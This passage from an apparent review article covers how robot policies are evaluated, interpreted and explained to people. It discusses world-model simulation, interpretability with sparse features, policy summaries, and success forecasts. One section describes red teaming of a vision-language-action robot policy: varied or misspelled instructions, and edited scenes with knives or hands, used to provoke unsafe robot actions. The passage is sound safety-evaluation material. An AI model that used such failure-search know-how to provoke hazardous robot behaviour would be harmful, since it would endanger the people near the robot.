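A world model makes mistakes, and the policy reacts to them as if they were real. The team found that Veo had trouble simulating contact between the hand and small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The videos also last only eight seconds, while a trial at Sena and Howard's plant tray took about 25. Over a longer run, differences between the video and reality have more time to grow.

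### Judging a run that has already happened

Ten months later, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a much closer match in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. They used six policies from RoboArena and the same 90 sessions for each, a total of 540 evaluations. Their world model generated a video of every session, and GPT-5, a language model that also accepts images, judged whether the robot had succeeded. The six policies' predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983 and were off by an average of 2.41 percentage points.

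These figures can't be compared with the Veo results, because no policy ran inside this world model. It received the first picture of a session and the policy's whole sequence of actions, and generated the rest of the video. Tu and colleagues don't explicitly say where the action sequences came from, but the sequences almost certainly came from the real runs, because a policy computes its later actions from camera pictures that don't exist until the robot has moved. The paper also shows each generated video next to the real video of the same session.

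The recorded actions already contain much of the information about how a run went. If the robot missed a block and went back for it, the recording includes the movement back, so the world model only has to predict what the movements did to the objects. The 540 evaluations therefore test how well the system can judge a run from its movements, and someone had to run the robot first to record them. A developer might use such a system to check human scoring, but could not use it to predict how a policy would do in a new kitchen.

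Tu and colleagues did run one test that required a forecast. In the simulated benchmark LIBERO-90, the policy π0.5 proposed four plans at each decision, the world model predicted the next few moments under each plan, and a separate scoring model picked the most promising one. The success rate rose from 27.8 to 30.0 per cent. If the robot tried each of the 90 tasks once, which would fit both figures, it went from 25 successes to 27.

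Tu and colleagues also identify a reason why world models may be too optimistic. Robot recordings consist mostly of successes, so a model trained on them tends to generate successful endings even when the actions should lead to failure. In one video, a cup stayed in mid-air after the gripper had opened. To correct this, they altered recorded actions, for example by opening the gripper at the wrong moment, and rewarded the model for videos that followed the altered actions and looked physically possible. After this training, the model showed the cup falling. But the success rates Veo predicted were too low, so a developer can't tell whether a new world model overestimates or underestimates success until she has compared its predictions with a real robot's results.

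### Accurate averages and wrong predictions

A world model can predict a policy's success rate closely and still be wrong about many individual sessions. Suppose a policy succeeds in 45 of 90 real sessions and the model predicts 47 successes. The predicted rate is off by only 2.2 percentage points, but the model could have counted 12 failures as successes and 10 successes as failures. It would then be wrong about 22 sessions, nearly a quarter of the total.

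An average success rate is enough to choose between two policies, but a person about to hand the robot a full glass wants to know whether the next trial will succeed. If she knows only that the robot succeeds in 66 per cent of trials, her best guess is always success, and she will be wrong about one time in three.

To do better, she would need to know what distinguishes the successful trials, such as the position of the glass. Sometimes little may distinguish them, because a generative policy can take different routes from the same position. The best possible forecast is then a probability for each route, which a developer could estimate by running the policy many times from the same picture.

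### Looking for failures on purpose

An accurate average over ordinary scenes will also miss behaviour that is rare in them. A developer can choose trials in which a failure is more likely, instead of waiting for one to appear. Deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail is called red teaming.

One approach is to vary the instruction. In embodied red teaming, a language model writes many requests for the same scene, and the developer looks for the ones the robot handles badly. The variations can be ordinary. The Veo study's standard tests included reworded requests, requests in Spanish, and a misspelled request to put the "brwn bar" into the "lnch bag".

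Another approach, predictive red teaming, introduced in early 2025, edits a photograph of the robot's surroundings and estimates how much the change will hurt performance before anyone tries it. According to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the original method based its estimate on how unusual the first image looked. The newer Veo simulator runs the policy through a whole episode, so it can also show what the robot would do.

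The Gemini Robotics team used it to look for dangerous behaviour. They generated pairs of a tabletop scene and a request, and had a language model discard the unsuitable ones. To be kept, a pair had to contain a hazard, such as a knife or a person's hand, and some ambiguity about what the robot should do. The danger also had to depend on both the scene and the request. The team left out requests that are dangerous whatever the robot does, such as pouring bleach over electronics, because a filter could block those without knowledge of the policy.

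In one simulated scene, the request was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still lying on it. The team rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. Because the simulation predicted specific actions before the robot carried them out, these cases are better evidence that it can predict behaviour than a correlation between averages would be. But the examples were selected, and the team doesn't report how many scenes they searched or how often an alarming video turned out to be wrong. A developer therefore can't tell how much to trust the next such video.

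The search saves robot time, but people had to score the generated videos by eye, and the team lists faster video generation among the improvements still to be made. When a video shows a fault, the developer also has to test the policy on a real robot, with props that can't hurt anyone, to be sure that the fault is in the policy and not in the video.

The teacher also can't turn the results into a failure rate. If 10 of 200 specially chosen scenes lead to a collision, the rate in ordinary use may be far below 5 per cent. If none does, she has learned how the robot behaves in those 200 scenes, but she can't use that to put an upper bound on the failure rate, as she could with randomly chosen trials.

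### Starting from the behaviour

A developer may already have a behaviour in mind and want to know which situations produce it. She can then treat the situation as the unknown. Writing s for a situation and b for the behaviour, Bayes' rule gives

p(s | b) ∝ p(b | s) · p(s)

The last term is how common the situation is, and the term before it is how often the policy behaves that way in that situation. Bayes-TrEx (for image classifiers) and RoCUS (for robot controllers), both from around 2021, draw examples from distributions of this kind.

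Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plant-picking arm swings out over the edge of the bench in 1 per cent of trials at 98 of the tray positions and in half of the trials at the two back corners. If all positions are equally common, the overall rate is just under 2 per cent, and a teacher who watched 36 random trials would have about an even chance of never seeing a swing. But just over half of all swings happen at the two corners, so a list of situations drawn from p(s | b) would show those corners repeatedly and make the pattern obvious.

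She could test all 100 positions, but varying lighting, plant height and clutter as well creates too many combinations, so the computer explores them step by step. At each step, it makes a small change to the current situation, runs the policy, and compares the two situations by how strongly the behaviour appears and how common each situation is. It always accepts a change that raises the product of these two quantities, and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, though less often the larger the drop. After enough steps, the situations it visits will follow the distribution.

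Each step needs at least one run of the policy. A thousand steps at the real tray would take about seven hours, not counting the time to reset the plants, so in practice the method needs a simulator. Its results are only as reliable as that simulator. The developer also has to say which features of the situation may vary and describe the behaviour precisely enough for a computer to measure it. She can use the method to find where the arm swings over the edge, but not to discover a behaviour she hasn't thought of.

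### Inside the network

In principle, a developer who understood how the network produces its actions could predict them in situations she had never simulated. Each layer between the camera picture and the action computes thousands of numbers, called activations, which seldom have a clear meaning individually. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. One feature might become active whenever the hand closes on something. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) sorts features into those tied to particular recordings or objects, those that respond to the present situation, and those that give evidence of what will come next.

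A feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it, just as the dashboard light accompanied braking. Researchers test whether the policy uses a feature by changing the feature's value while the robot is running. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a test that holds a feature at a large value.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) suppress features instead. They use the path of the hand to find events such as a grasp or a release, then look for features whose activity changes at those moments. In OpenVLA, suppressing one such feature measurably lowered the success rate. In π0.5, suppressing features had little effect on the part of the network that handles pictures and words. The part that generates movements broke down when they suppressed almost any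 of its high-ranking features.

They also replaced OpenVLA's activations with versions the autoencoder reconstructed from its features. In one middle layer, the features captured 99.9 per cent of the variation in the activations, yet the robot's success rate fell from 68 per cent to zero. OpenVLA picks each part of an action from a fixed set of values, so a tiny error can make it choose the wrong value, and these mistakes build up. The π0.5 model, which produces continuous movements, still succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time after the same replacement. Features that capture almost all the variation can therefore still leave out information that determines the robot's next action, and the developer can only find this out by running the robot.

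Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, made a larger change. They recorded the activations of π0.5 during one task and copied some of them into the network while it processed a different scene. The robot followed the movements of the recorded task 99.6 per cent of the time, whereas random numbers of the same size did not have this effect. In two other models, the figures were only 52 and 57 per cent. On a real arm, copying activations between two tasks made the robot do the recorded task in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded place, the arm still went to the old place in all 50 trials and closed on whatever was there.

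Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed positions, and that this explains why robots fail in benchmarks that move the objects. The real-arm test doesn't support a conclusion this broad. The copied activations came from a run with the object in its old place and, as expected, sent the arm there. Without them, the same policy moved the arm to the object's new position. The experiment shows that these activations carry a location and control the movement, but a developer who used it to predict that the policy would miss the moved object even without the copied activations would have been wrong.

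Another of their results shows that knowing what information a network contains may not be enough to predict what it will do. A simple classifier given only a policy's activations could identify the kind of instruction the policy had received more than 99 per cent of the time. But when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

Grant and colleagues derive three predictions from their account, more than most such work offers. The first is that moving objects away from their usual places will cause failures, which the benchmarks had already shown. The second is that changing a robot's goal requires changing the part of the network that handles pictures and words, and their own experiments fit this. The third is that copied activations will have less effect on policies trained on more varied data. Ten times as many demonstrations made no difference, but they cite another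 group's findings to support the prediction about variety. All three predictions describe general tendencies and don't specify what a particular robot will do in a new scene.

*SAFE* (2025) is the most direct attempt at a forecast, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the features. It trains a detector on the activations from successful and failed runs, and the detector then estimates during a new run how likely the robot is to fail. The detector also works on tasks outside its training data, in simulation and on real robots. It can warn in time for the robot to stop, but only once the run has begun, and the warning is a single number that doesn't distinguish a missed grasp from a collision.

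Researchers have not yet used these methods to determine how π0.7 performs tasks it wasn't taught. Grant and colleagues note that the model may be combining skills or may just have memorised a larger stock of movements, and suggest that experiments like theirs could help to tell which. The answer would affect how well a developer should expect the robot to handle an appliance that appears in none of its recordings.

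## Showing the teacher what the robot has learned

A developer with a simulator can test a policy in hundreds of situations, but the teacher who chooses the next demonstration usually sees none of the results. Sena and Howard tried two ways of showing teachers such results during the lesson, and measured whether this improved their teaching.

### A picture of the starting points

In their first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics taught the light arm to get through the flat maze. They each had a minute to get used to the arm, then taught it in three separate lessons. In one, they had no feedback and gave as many demonstrations as they thought the robot needed. In another, they saw a picture of the maze after every demonstration. The picture showed the path the robot would now take from each of the 140 points in the test grid, in green if it reached the goal without crossing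 an obstacle or boundary, and in red if it didn't.

In the remaining lesson, the teachers saw the same picture and had to follow rules about where to demonstrate. They could start anywhere, but then had to add demonstrations within 4 cm of the first one until green paths surrounded it. Then they worked outwards towards the area with the most red, always staying within 4 cm of a successful starting point.

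Sena and Howard counted demonstrations until the robot could handle 90 per cent of the grid, or counted all of them if it never did. Median teaching efficiency was 7.6 per cent without feedback, 13.4 per cent with the picture, and 14 per cent with the picture and the rules. At 13.4 per cent, a teacher covers 90 per cent of the grid in about seven demonstrations. Sena and Howard describe the effect of the picture as an improvement of about 180 per cent, but this figure is the new efficiency as a percentage of the old one (13.4 / 7.6 = 1.76), so the gain is about 76 per cent. Adding the rules made no significant difference.

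Without feedback, people tended to give too few demonstrations, probably because they overestimated how far the robot would generalise, and only 7 of the 30 taught it reasonably well. When they were shown a picture of what the robot had learned, all of them got close to full coverage.

Practice may account for some of the gain, because everyone taught in all three conditions and Sena and Howard don't mention varying the order. The gain also doesn't prove that the teachers' beliefs became more accurate, since a teacher who has such a picture can aim for the red areas with little need for her own belief about what the robot has learned.

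### Five plants after every demonstration

The picture works for a flat maze, where each path is a line on a page. For the plant tray, with its seven-jointed arm and 100 targets, Sena and Howard had the robot show its ability by attempting some of the plants. They had to decide which plants it should attempt.

The teachers were 36 workers at a horticultural site, in four groups of nine. Each worker gave three lessons of up to 15 minutes. The first group got no feedback during a lesson and could watch the robot only afterwards. In the second group, the robot repeated each demonstration immediately. The third group could ask the robot to attempt any plant at any time. After every demonstration in the fourth group, the robot attempted the same five plants, one in each corner of the tray and one in the middle.

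| Feedback during the lesson | Mean efficiency, all lessons | Mean efficiency, third lesson | Ambiguous demonstrations | Undemonstrated states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 11.4% | 54 | 499 |
| Replay of the last demonstration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Tests chosen by the teacher | 15.3% | 13.7% | 39 | 485 |
| Five fixed tests | 23.5% | 27.0% | 6 | 827 |

The five fixed tests gave significantly higher efficiency than any other condition. The paper's figure of 169 per cent is again a ratio, and the gain over the average of the other three groups is about 68 per cent.

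Replays did little to improve efficiency because they show nothing about plants the teacher hasn't demonstrated. They did help people notice slips. Nobody in the replay group demonstrated a different plant from the one they had announced, which happened three or four times in each of the other groups.

Teachers who chose their own tests did little better than those with no feedback. Sena and Howard conclude that novices can't be expected to know how to test for generalisation without training. This is a likely explanation, but the paper doesn't report which plants the teachers tested or how often, so some may have asked for too few tests.

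The group with the fixed tests also left the most undemonstrated states, the positions that the robot still couldn't handle at the end. Each group gave 27 lessons on a tray of 100 plants. If the counts cover all the lessons, robots in the fixed-test group still couldn't pick about 31 per cent of the plants, compared with 18 per cent in the group that chose its own tests.

Sena and Howard suggest that the teachers either stopped too early, thinking the robot had seen enough, or ran out of time. They could easily have run out of time, because each round of five test attempts takes about two minutes. A 15-minute lesson has room for at most seven rounds, even if the demonstrations take no time.

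This makes the main result harder to interpret, because a teacher who stops early can have high efficiency even if the robot has mastered less of the tray. Some of the fixed-test group's advantage may come from giving fewer demonstrations. But the time limit was the same in every lesson, so it doesn't by itself explain why this group did best in its third lesson, when the other groups were below their own averages.

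A fixed set of tests also becomes less informative if the teacher uses the test plants in her demonstrations. If she sees the robot miss the plant in the back left corner and shows it how to pick that plant, its next attempt there only tests whether it can repeat what she showed it.

### Choosing the moments that matter

Five revealing plants were easy to choose because only the plant's position varied. Traffic offers no such obvious set of examples, and most of what a car does in it is uneventful. Researchers have therefore developed policy summaries, which show people a small selection of a policy's behaviour.

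*Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) briefly describes one of these methods, Highlights. Highlights shows what the robot does in situations where the best and worst actions differ most in Q, the total future reward after an action (that is, where max Q − min Q is largest).

Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, a thesis that also contains the experiments with the sorting robot, compares the best action with the average one instead. A situation is a critical state if

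max Q − mean Q > t

for some threshold t. The two measures can disagree. Suppose the robot has ten possible actions in each of two situations. In one, nine actions are worth 10 and the other is worth −50. The gap between best and worst is 60, but the gap between best and average is only 6, because almost anything the robot does will be fine. In the other situation, one action is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0. Now the gap between best and worst is only 10, but the gap between best and average is 9. Highlights would pick the situation with one disastrous action, and Huang's measure would pick the one in which the robot has to know what to do.

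Huang also defines critical situations without Q, as those where the policy's entropy is low. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible actions. This definition makes sense only if the policy is undecided wherever its choice doesn't matter, so Huang trained the policies with a type of reinforcement learning that gives extra reward for acting randomly. Even so, the definition based on Q was more reliable.

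To see how people respond to mistakes in such a summary, Huang made up sets of critical states for the video game Pong and showed them to 72 people. People trusted the program less when a set showed the paddle moving the wrong way. Their ratings didn't fall significantly when a set left out an important situation or included a harmless one. Viewers can see a wrong movement, but they only notice that a situation is missing if they think of it themselves.

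The main study used two neural networks that steered simulated cars. Policy A had trained for 10,000 rounds and policy B for 3,000. They crashed about equally often, A once in 700 time steps and B once in 640, but B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A could handle. Sixty people learned about both policies, each by watching a minute of driving, seeing what the policy did in random situations, or seeing what it did in ten critical states. To avoid showing ten versions of the same scene, Huang's program took the most critical tenth of 10,000 moments, grouped them into ten clusters, and used the most critical moment from each.

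The participants then said whether they would take over the steering in new situations. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from B than from A. People who had watched a minute of ordinary driving also tended to rate A higher, but less consistently. A person choosing between two policies may therefore learn more from ten well-chosen moments than from watching each one drive for a minute.

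### Examples chosen to correct a belief

Critical states are the same for every viewer, but Huang also tried choosing examples according to what the viewer already believes. The method assumes that people infer a car's reward from its driving, much as a robot infers a reward from a teacher's demonstrations. The reward is a set of weights on five features, including distance from other cars, acceleration and turning. A program estimates how probable the viewer thinks each of 1,000 possible sets is. At each step it picks the example that would most increase the probability she gives to the car's real weights.

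A cautious car and an aggressive one behave alike on an empty road, so an example from there doesn't show which kind the car is. When merging into a lane with another car in it, the cautious one may drop behind, while the aggressive one may speed up and cut in front. In two thirds of Huang's 21,216 simulated situations, the other car made no difference to the driving.

A perfect reasoner could identify the right set of weights from a single example, because in one situation every wrong set led to a slightly different path from the real one. People don't notice such small differences. Huang got better results with a program that assumed viewers would rule out a set of weights only if it led to a visibly different path. People who watched its examples were better at picking the car's path out of four options in new situations than people who had seen only the single example, but not reliably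 better than people who had seen eight situations chosen at random.

Gaps in the examples were part of the problem. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think that it always merged in front. In situations where it would merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen neither manoeuvre. The number of examples by itself had no measurable effect.

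Huang then made the program include examples of both possible manoeuvres in each of four kinds of traffic. People who saw this selection did better than those who had seen the random one. The evidence is weak, though, because chance alone would produce such a difference nearly 5 per cent of the time and Huang made several comparisons. People who saw random examples with the same coverage did not do significantly better than those who had seen the original random ones.

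The program also needs information about which features the viewer considers. In simulations, viewers who ignored acceleration or turning learned much less from the examples.

### Examples the viewer doesn't expect

An example adds nothing to what the viewer knows if she would have predicted it anyway. Lee's method therefore compares the path the robot takes with the path the viewer probably expects. His robots move on small grids. One of them delivers a package and goes round mud if the detour is short enough. The viewers know which features affect the reward, but have to work out how much each is worth. If w stands for the weights and μ for how often each feature occurs along a path, then a robot that always takes the best path satisfies

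w · (μ_robot − μ_expected) ≥ 0

Suppose the robot takes the path with the lowest total penalty, where each step adds 1 and crossing a patch of mud adds an extra m. The viewer expects the robot to take five steps, one of them through mud, but it takes seven steps and avoids the mud. So 7 must be no more than 5 + m, which means m is at least 2. On another grid, she expects it to take nine steps to avoid the mud, but it goes straight through in five. Here 5 + m must be no more than 9, so m is at most 4. If she had expected the right path on both grids, she would have learned nothing from either.

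In an experiment with 212 people, examples chosen in this way did no better overall than an earlier method, which compared the robot's path only with small deviations from it. On the hardest tests, people who saw the unexpected examples predicted the robot's whole path correctly 44 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the others. On the easiest tests, they were right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the others. They also found their examples more demanding. The differences in accuracy came from only one of the three grids, so they may reflect that task more than the method.

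Lee had more success when he tested the viewers during the lesson. After each group of examples, the viewer had to draw the path that the robot would take on a new grid. If she got it wrong, she saw the right path and another example, then took more tests until she succeeded. In the final tests, the paths these viewers predicted fell short of the best possible reward by an average of 0.24, which was 43 per cent less than the 0.42 for people who had only watched examples. The number of examples and tests was about the same in each condition. The share of exactly correct paths did not differ significantly, so the benefit was mainly that people made smaller errors when they predicted the wrong path.

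Even with these tests, 28 of the 68 people who guessed the delivery robot's weights afterwards got the sign of at least one wrong. Lee takes this as further evidence that people don't work out a reward as systematically as his model assumes. People can evidently predict a robot's path fairly well and still be wrong about why it takes that path.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* tries a technique from mathematics lessons, in which pupils find and correct someone else's mistake. Thirty-nine people learned about the delivery robot and another robot that could pick up a skateboard to move with less effort. One group predicted the robot's path, as in Lee's tests. A second group also explained their predictions. A third group saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it and corrected it. The wrong paths were based on common mistakes by Lee's participants.

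A day or so later, the 30 people who came back took another test. The two groups that had written explanations did slightly better than before, and the group that had only made predictions did slightly worse. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the data supported none of the study's six hypotheses. According to the abstract, the findings suggest better retention, but the groups at the second test, with 8 to 12 people each, were too small to support that.

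The written explanations are more informative. Most people who gave them reasoned about costs and rewards, as Huang's and Lee's methods assume, and generally predicted the robot's behaviour better than those who said they were copying earlier examples. However, the participants already knew that the robots were weighing costs and rewards, which made this kind of reasoning more likely.

### A driving test for rewards

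If a robot's behaviour follows from a few weights, a short test could certify that it is aligned with a person's values. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the smallest number of questions that can establish this. They analyse exact verification for rational agents, which always take the best action according to their own reward. They also propose approximate tests and try them on grids and in a driving simulation. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can be enough for an infinite set of environments.

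The mud example shows how this is possible. Suppose the owner wants the robot to take two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, but not four. If a rational robot makes the right choice in both cases, its penalty for crossing mud must be between 2 and 4 steps. Those two trials are enough to show that it will make the right choice on any map, however large, where it only has to decide whether to go round one patch of mud, because a detour between the same two squares on a grid always adds an even number of steps. If the owner knew nothing about how the robot made its choices, two successes in random trials would only put an upper bound of 78 per cent on its failure rate.

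The extra certainty comes from assuming that the robot has a reward, that the owner knows which features the reward depends on, and that the robot acts on it correctly everywhere. A robot that had memorised its movements on the two test maps would also pass, but could drive through the mud on a third.

### Using these methods with large robot models

Vision-language-action models don't fit most of these assumptions. They usually learn by copying actions, so they may have no reward that a teacher could infer or a test could certify. Huang warns that the method of correcting beliefs about a reward doesn't apply directly to policies trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, because these may not act optimally under any reward. Lee reports an earlier study in which telling people the reward weights worked better than showing them examples chosen by Highlights, but a cloned policy has no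 reward weights to tell them.

Critical states would be easier to adapt in one respect, since they don't require a list of features, but entropy is an unreliable way to find them in a cloned policy. Low entropy means that the people who gave the demonstrations acted alike, whether or not the choice was important. Suppose a grower carries plants past a tall pot on the left half the time and on the right the other half, but always carries them across the empty bench at the same height. The policy will be undecided beside the pot, where a wrong movement could knock it over, and almost certain above the bench, where the movement hardly matters. A summary based on entropy would then show the bench and leave out the pot. The developer could use Q instead, but would have to train a second network to estimate it, and that network could also be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

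Sena and Howard's tests require neither a reward nor Q, but the teacher must know what will vary. If ten things can vary, such as the lighting, the wording of the request and the height of the plant, and each has two extremes, testing all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of extremes would take about seven hours at 25 seconds per attempt. A world model could generate videos of the attempts instead, but its mistakes would distort what the teacher learns about the policy's behaviour.

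Asking the teacher for predictions is easier to transfer. She can choose a few different situations, write down what she expects the robot to do in each, and then watch. She doesn't need to know how the policy works, and each wrong prediction shows her where the robot's behaviour differs from what she believed. With a generative policy, she would have to repeat each trial several times. Lee tested this kind of exercise only with simulated robots that always took the best path, and his program also chose the follow-up examples. The benefit for someone teaching a large model may therefore be smaller.

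### When a display makes people more confident

A display can change how confident people are without making them more accurate. In Huang's driving study, participants who saw critical states were less inclined than the other groups to take over from either car, including the one with more faults. They distinguished better between the two policies, but the study had no independent standard for how often they should have taken over, so their greater trust in the cars may have been justified or excessive.

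Selected examples can also make people less accurate about situations they haven't seen, as happened to those who saw the car merge only in front. And a signal that people misread can reassure them for no good reason, as the PR2's glances did when teachers took them for nods.

In Lee's study, by contrast, people who took tests during the lesson made better predictions than those who only watched, but they did not rate their own understanding any higher. Asking them whether the lesson had helped would not have revealed the improvement.

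The picture of the maze was unlikely to make teachers overconfident, because it showed both failures and successes across the whole starting area. Five successful attempts at a tray are easier to misread. If a robot using the mixture model succeeds in all four corners and the middle, that is a good sign that it can handle the plants in between. A large model that has learned a shortcut could pick the same five plants and still fail when someone changes the tray.

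## Deciding which tasks to give the robot

After watching the robot pick five plants, a grower may let it clear the whole tray, and after a good week she may ask it to water the seedlings too. She chooses tasks based on what she believes the robot can do, so how well it performs in use depends on her judgement as well as its skill. A more capable robot can therefore be worth less to its owner than a less capable one.

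### How the better robot can do worse

Suppose a household has 100 tasks. Robot A has mastered 40 of them, and its owner knows which ones and gives it only those. Robot B has mastered the same 40 and 20 more. It looks so skilful that its owner gives it 90 tasks, including all 60 it has mastered. Robot A succeeds at all its tasks, while robot B succeeds at 60 out of 90, or 67 per cent.

B has a lower success rate than A but gets 20 more tasks done, so it isn't necessarily the worse robot. If each success adds 1 to a robot's value and each failure subtracts c, A is worth 40 and B is worth 60 − 30c. B is therefore worth less than A when c is more than two thirds, and worth nothing when c is 2. An owner who knew B's limits would get a value of 60 from it, so this owner's false belief reduces the value she gets by 30c.

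Underestimating the robot is also wasteful, but the loss is limited. If B's owner gave it only 30 of its 60 tasks, she would lose the benefit of the other 30, no matter how bad a failure would be.

If the robot succeeds at a task with probability p, giving it the task pays on average when p is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 50 per cent if a failure does as much harm as a success does good (c = 1), 90 per cent if the harm is 9 times the benefit (c = 9), and 99 per cent if it is 99 times the benefit (c = 99). After twenty successes in a row, the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9 per cent, so a cautious owner could justify giving the robot the task only if c is about 6 or less. For c = 99, she would need about 300 successes in a row, all in conditions like those in which she means to use the robot.

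### Evidence from language models in 2024

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) makes this argument about language models. It defines the human generalisation function, b(x | x′, f), as a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, once she has seen its answer to another question, x′. In Sena and Howard's terms, the function describes how ω turns an observed trial into a belief about an unobserved one.

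In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, a gap that few people would expect. If users conclude that the second model can do all three, and ask it equal numbers of each kind of question, it will be right 67 per cent of the time. Users who understand the first model will ask it only arithmetic questions, and it will always be right. Vafa and colleagues prove that a weaker model can be right more often than a stronger one whenever the stronger one can answer every question the weaker one can, as long as each model gets some questions right and some wrong. The proof does not show that people actually choose questions badly enough for this to happen.

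The researchers collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise in an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could then revise her estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks on subjects from law to moral philosophy. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimates, so the researchers used a program to find pairs more likely to change them.

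Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict the revisions, and used its predictions as a stand-in for people's beliefs about eight larger models. They scored how well those beliefs matched each model's actual answers, varying the penalty for confidence in a wrong answer. At the penalty corresponding to the 50 per cent threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst (0.466). At the 99 per cent threshold, Alpaca had the best score (0.392) and GPT-4 the worst (0.379).

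That reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. The gap at the 99 per cent threshold is only 0.013, from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The researchers also divide each model's score by the highest score it could have had. With such a heavy penalty, the result then depends almost entirely on how confident people are about the questions a model gets wrong, and hardly on how many there are. The reversal therefore suggests that people were slightly worse at anticipating GPT-4's errors than Alpaca's. A user could still have lost less with GPT-4, because it made fewer errors. The participants also didn't know which model they were judging, and never had to decide whether to use it.

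All eight models are now several generations old, but the finding about people may be less out of date. A 2024 study by Dreyfuss and Raux, which *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises, found that people judge what a language model can do by what humans find difficult, although this is a poor guide to its abilities. One failure that Vafa and colleagues illustrate fits this pattern. Participants who saw a model correctly work out a quantity in economics became more confident that it could do a simple sum, but it got the sum wrong.

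A similar mistake is easy to make with robots. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested general-purpose robot policies, without extra training, on simulated tasks that require some common sense. No policy succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on any task. On tasks requiring physical reasoning, success fell below 20 per cent when something hid or covered the object, and to zero when the object was inside a container. A person who can pick up a cup can also take it out of a box, so an owner who has seen the robot pick up a cup has little reason to expect trouble with the box.

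### What people want to know before they choose

Sheidlower and colleagues asked people to predict whether a robot would succeed, and also tested which information helped. They recruited 112 people for this online part of their study, later excluding 11, and used 16 tasks from published tests of three robot systems, such as putting a bottle of tea in a refrigerator door. Before each task, participants saw some combination of four kinds of information, or none. The table shows how many found each kind useful.

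| Information | Example | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Past success rate on a similar task | Succeeded 4 times out of 5 | 84% |
| Robot's forecast of its success rate | Expects to succeed 1 time in 5 | 79% |
| Past failure on a similar task | Grasped the can, then stopped | 71% |
| Robot's forecast of how it may fail | May pick up the wrong object | 63% |

Participants mostly interpreted the success rates as an expert would, and were more willing to have the robot do a task in their own home when the rate was higher. Descriptions of failures made them feel better informed but no more comfortable, which is reasonable, since knowing that the robot may drop a vase is a reason to stay near it. Success rates can also make people overconfident. When participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, its average success rate was only about 76 per cent. If a failure does ten times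 as much harm as a success does good, the robot needs a success rate of 91 per cent to be worth using.

In written answers, 31 participants preferred the robot's past results and 30 preferred its forecasts, though many used both. Each makes up for a weakness in the other, because past results are real but come from a different task, while a forecast is about the task in question but may be inaccurate. Nineteen participants said the usefulness of past results depended on how similar the two tasks were. One participant used the forecast to judge whether the robot would succeed and its past performance to judge whether to believe the forecast.

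The researchers then asked 14 people in a university lobby to watch a robot arm try to put cans of soup on a shelf, which it sometimes failed to do. These participants also found all four kinds of information useful, but some thought more about the consequences of failure, including one who worried about a can landing on her ceramic floor.

In the online study, Sheidlower and colleagues presented measured results as the robot's own forecasts, so participants never saw a forecast that was badly wrong. The forecast of the success rate was the only kind of information that significantly improved participants' predictions, but even with it, those predictions were wrong more than a third of the time.

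### How a robot can forecast its own success

A robot's forecasts are calibrated if it succeeds in 80 per cent of the trials for which it forecasts an 80 per cent chance of success, and the same holds for every other percentage. A policy that has learned from demonstrations doesn't automatically make calibrated forecasts. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that imitating a teacher's actions doesn't explicitly teach the policy whether its own behaviour will succeed.

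Some models do produce a number that looks like confidence. OpenVLA, for instance, assigns a probability to each value it can choose for a part of a movement. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, averaged the probabilities of the chosen values and checked whether the average predicted success in simulated tasks. The average was often a poor predictor before the robot moved, became more accurate until about halfway through the task, and then stopped improving or got worse. The probabilities concern the next movement, so they can be high even after the robot has knocked over a bottle and can no longer complete the task.

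Rewording an instruction can also change these probabilities. When Zollo and Zemel averaged OpenVLA's confidence over 20 wordings of the same instruction, its calibration error fell by up to about 40 per cent.

Models that output continuous movements, such as π0.5, provide no such probabilities, so *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses familiarity instead. It assigns a random list of +1s and −1s to every moment of the successful demonstrations and trains a small network to predict the list from the policy's internal activations. If a situation occurred only once, the network can learn its list exactly. If it occurred n times with n different lists, the best prediction is their average, in which the +1s and −1s largely cancel. The average square of the numbers in that prediction is about 1/n, so a small output means the situation is familiar. The network also accounts for progress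 through the task, because an open hand is normal before a grasp and a bad sign after it. A simple formula, fitted to trials with known outcomes, then converts the familiarity score into a probability of success.

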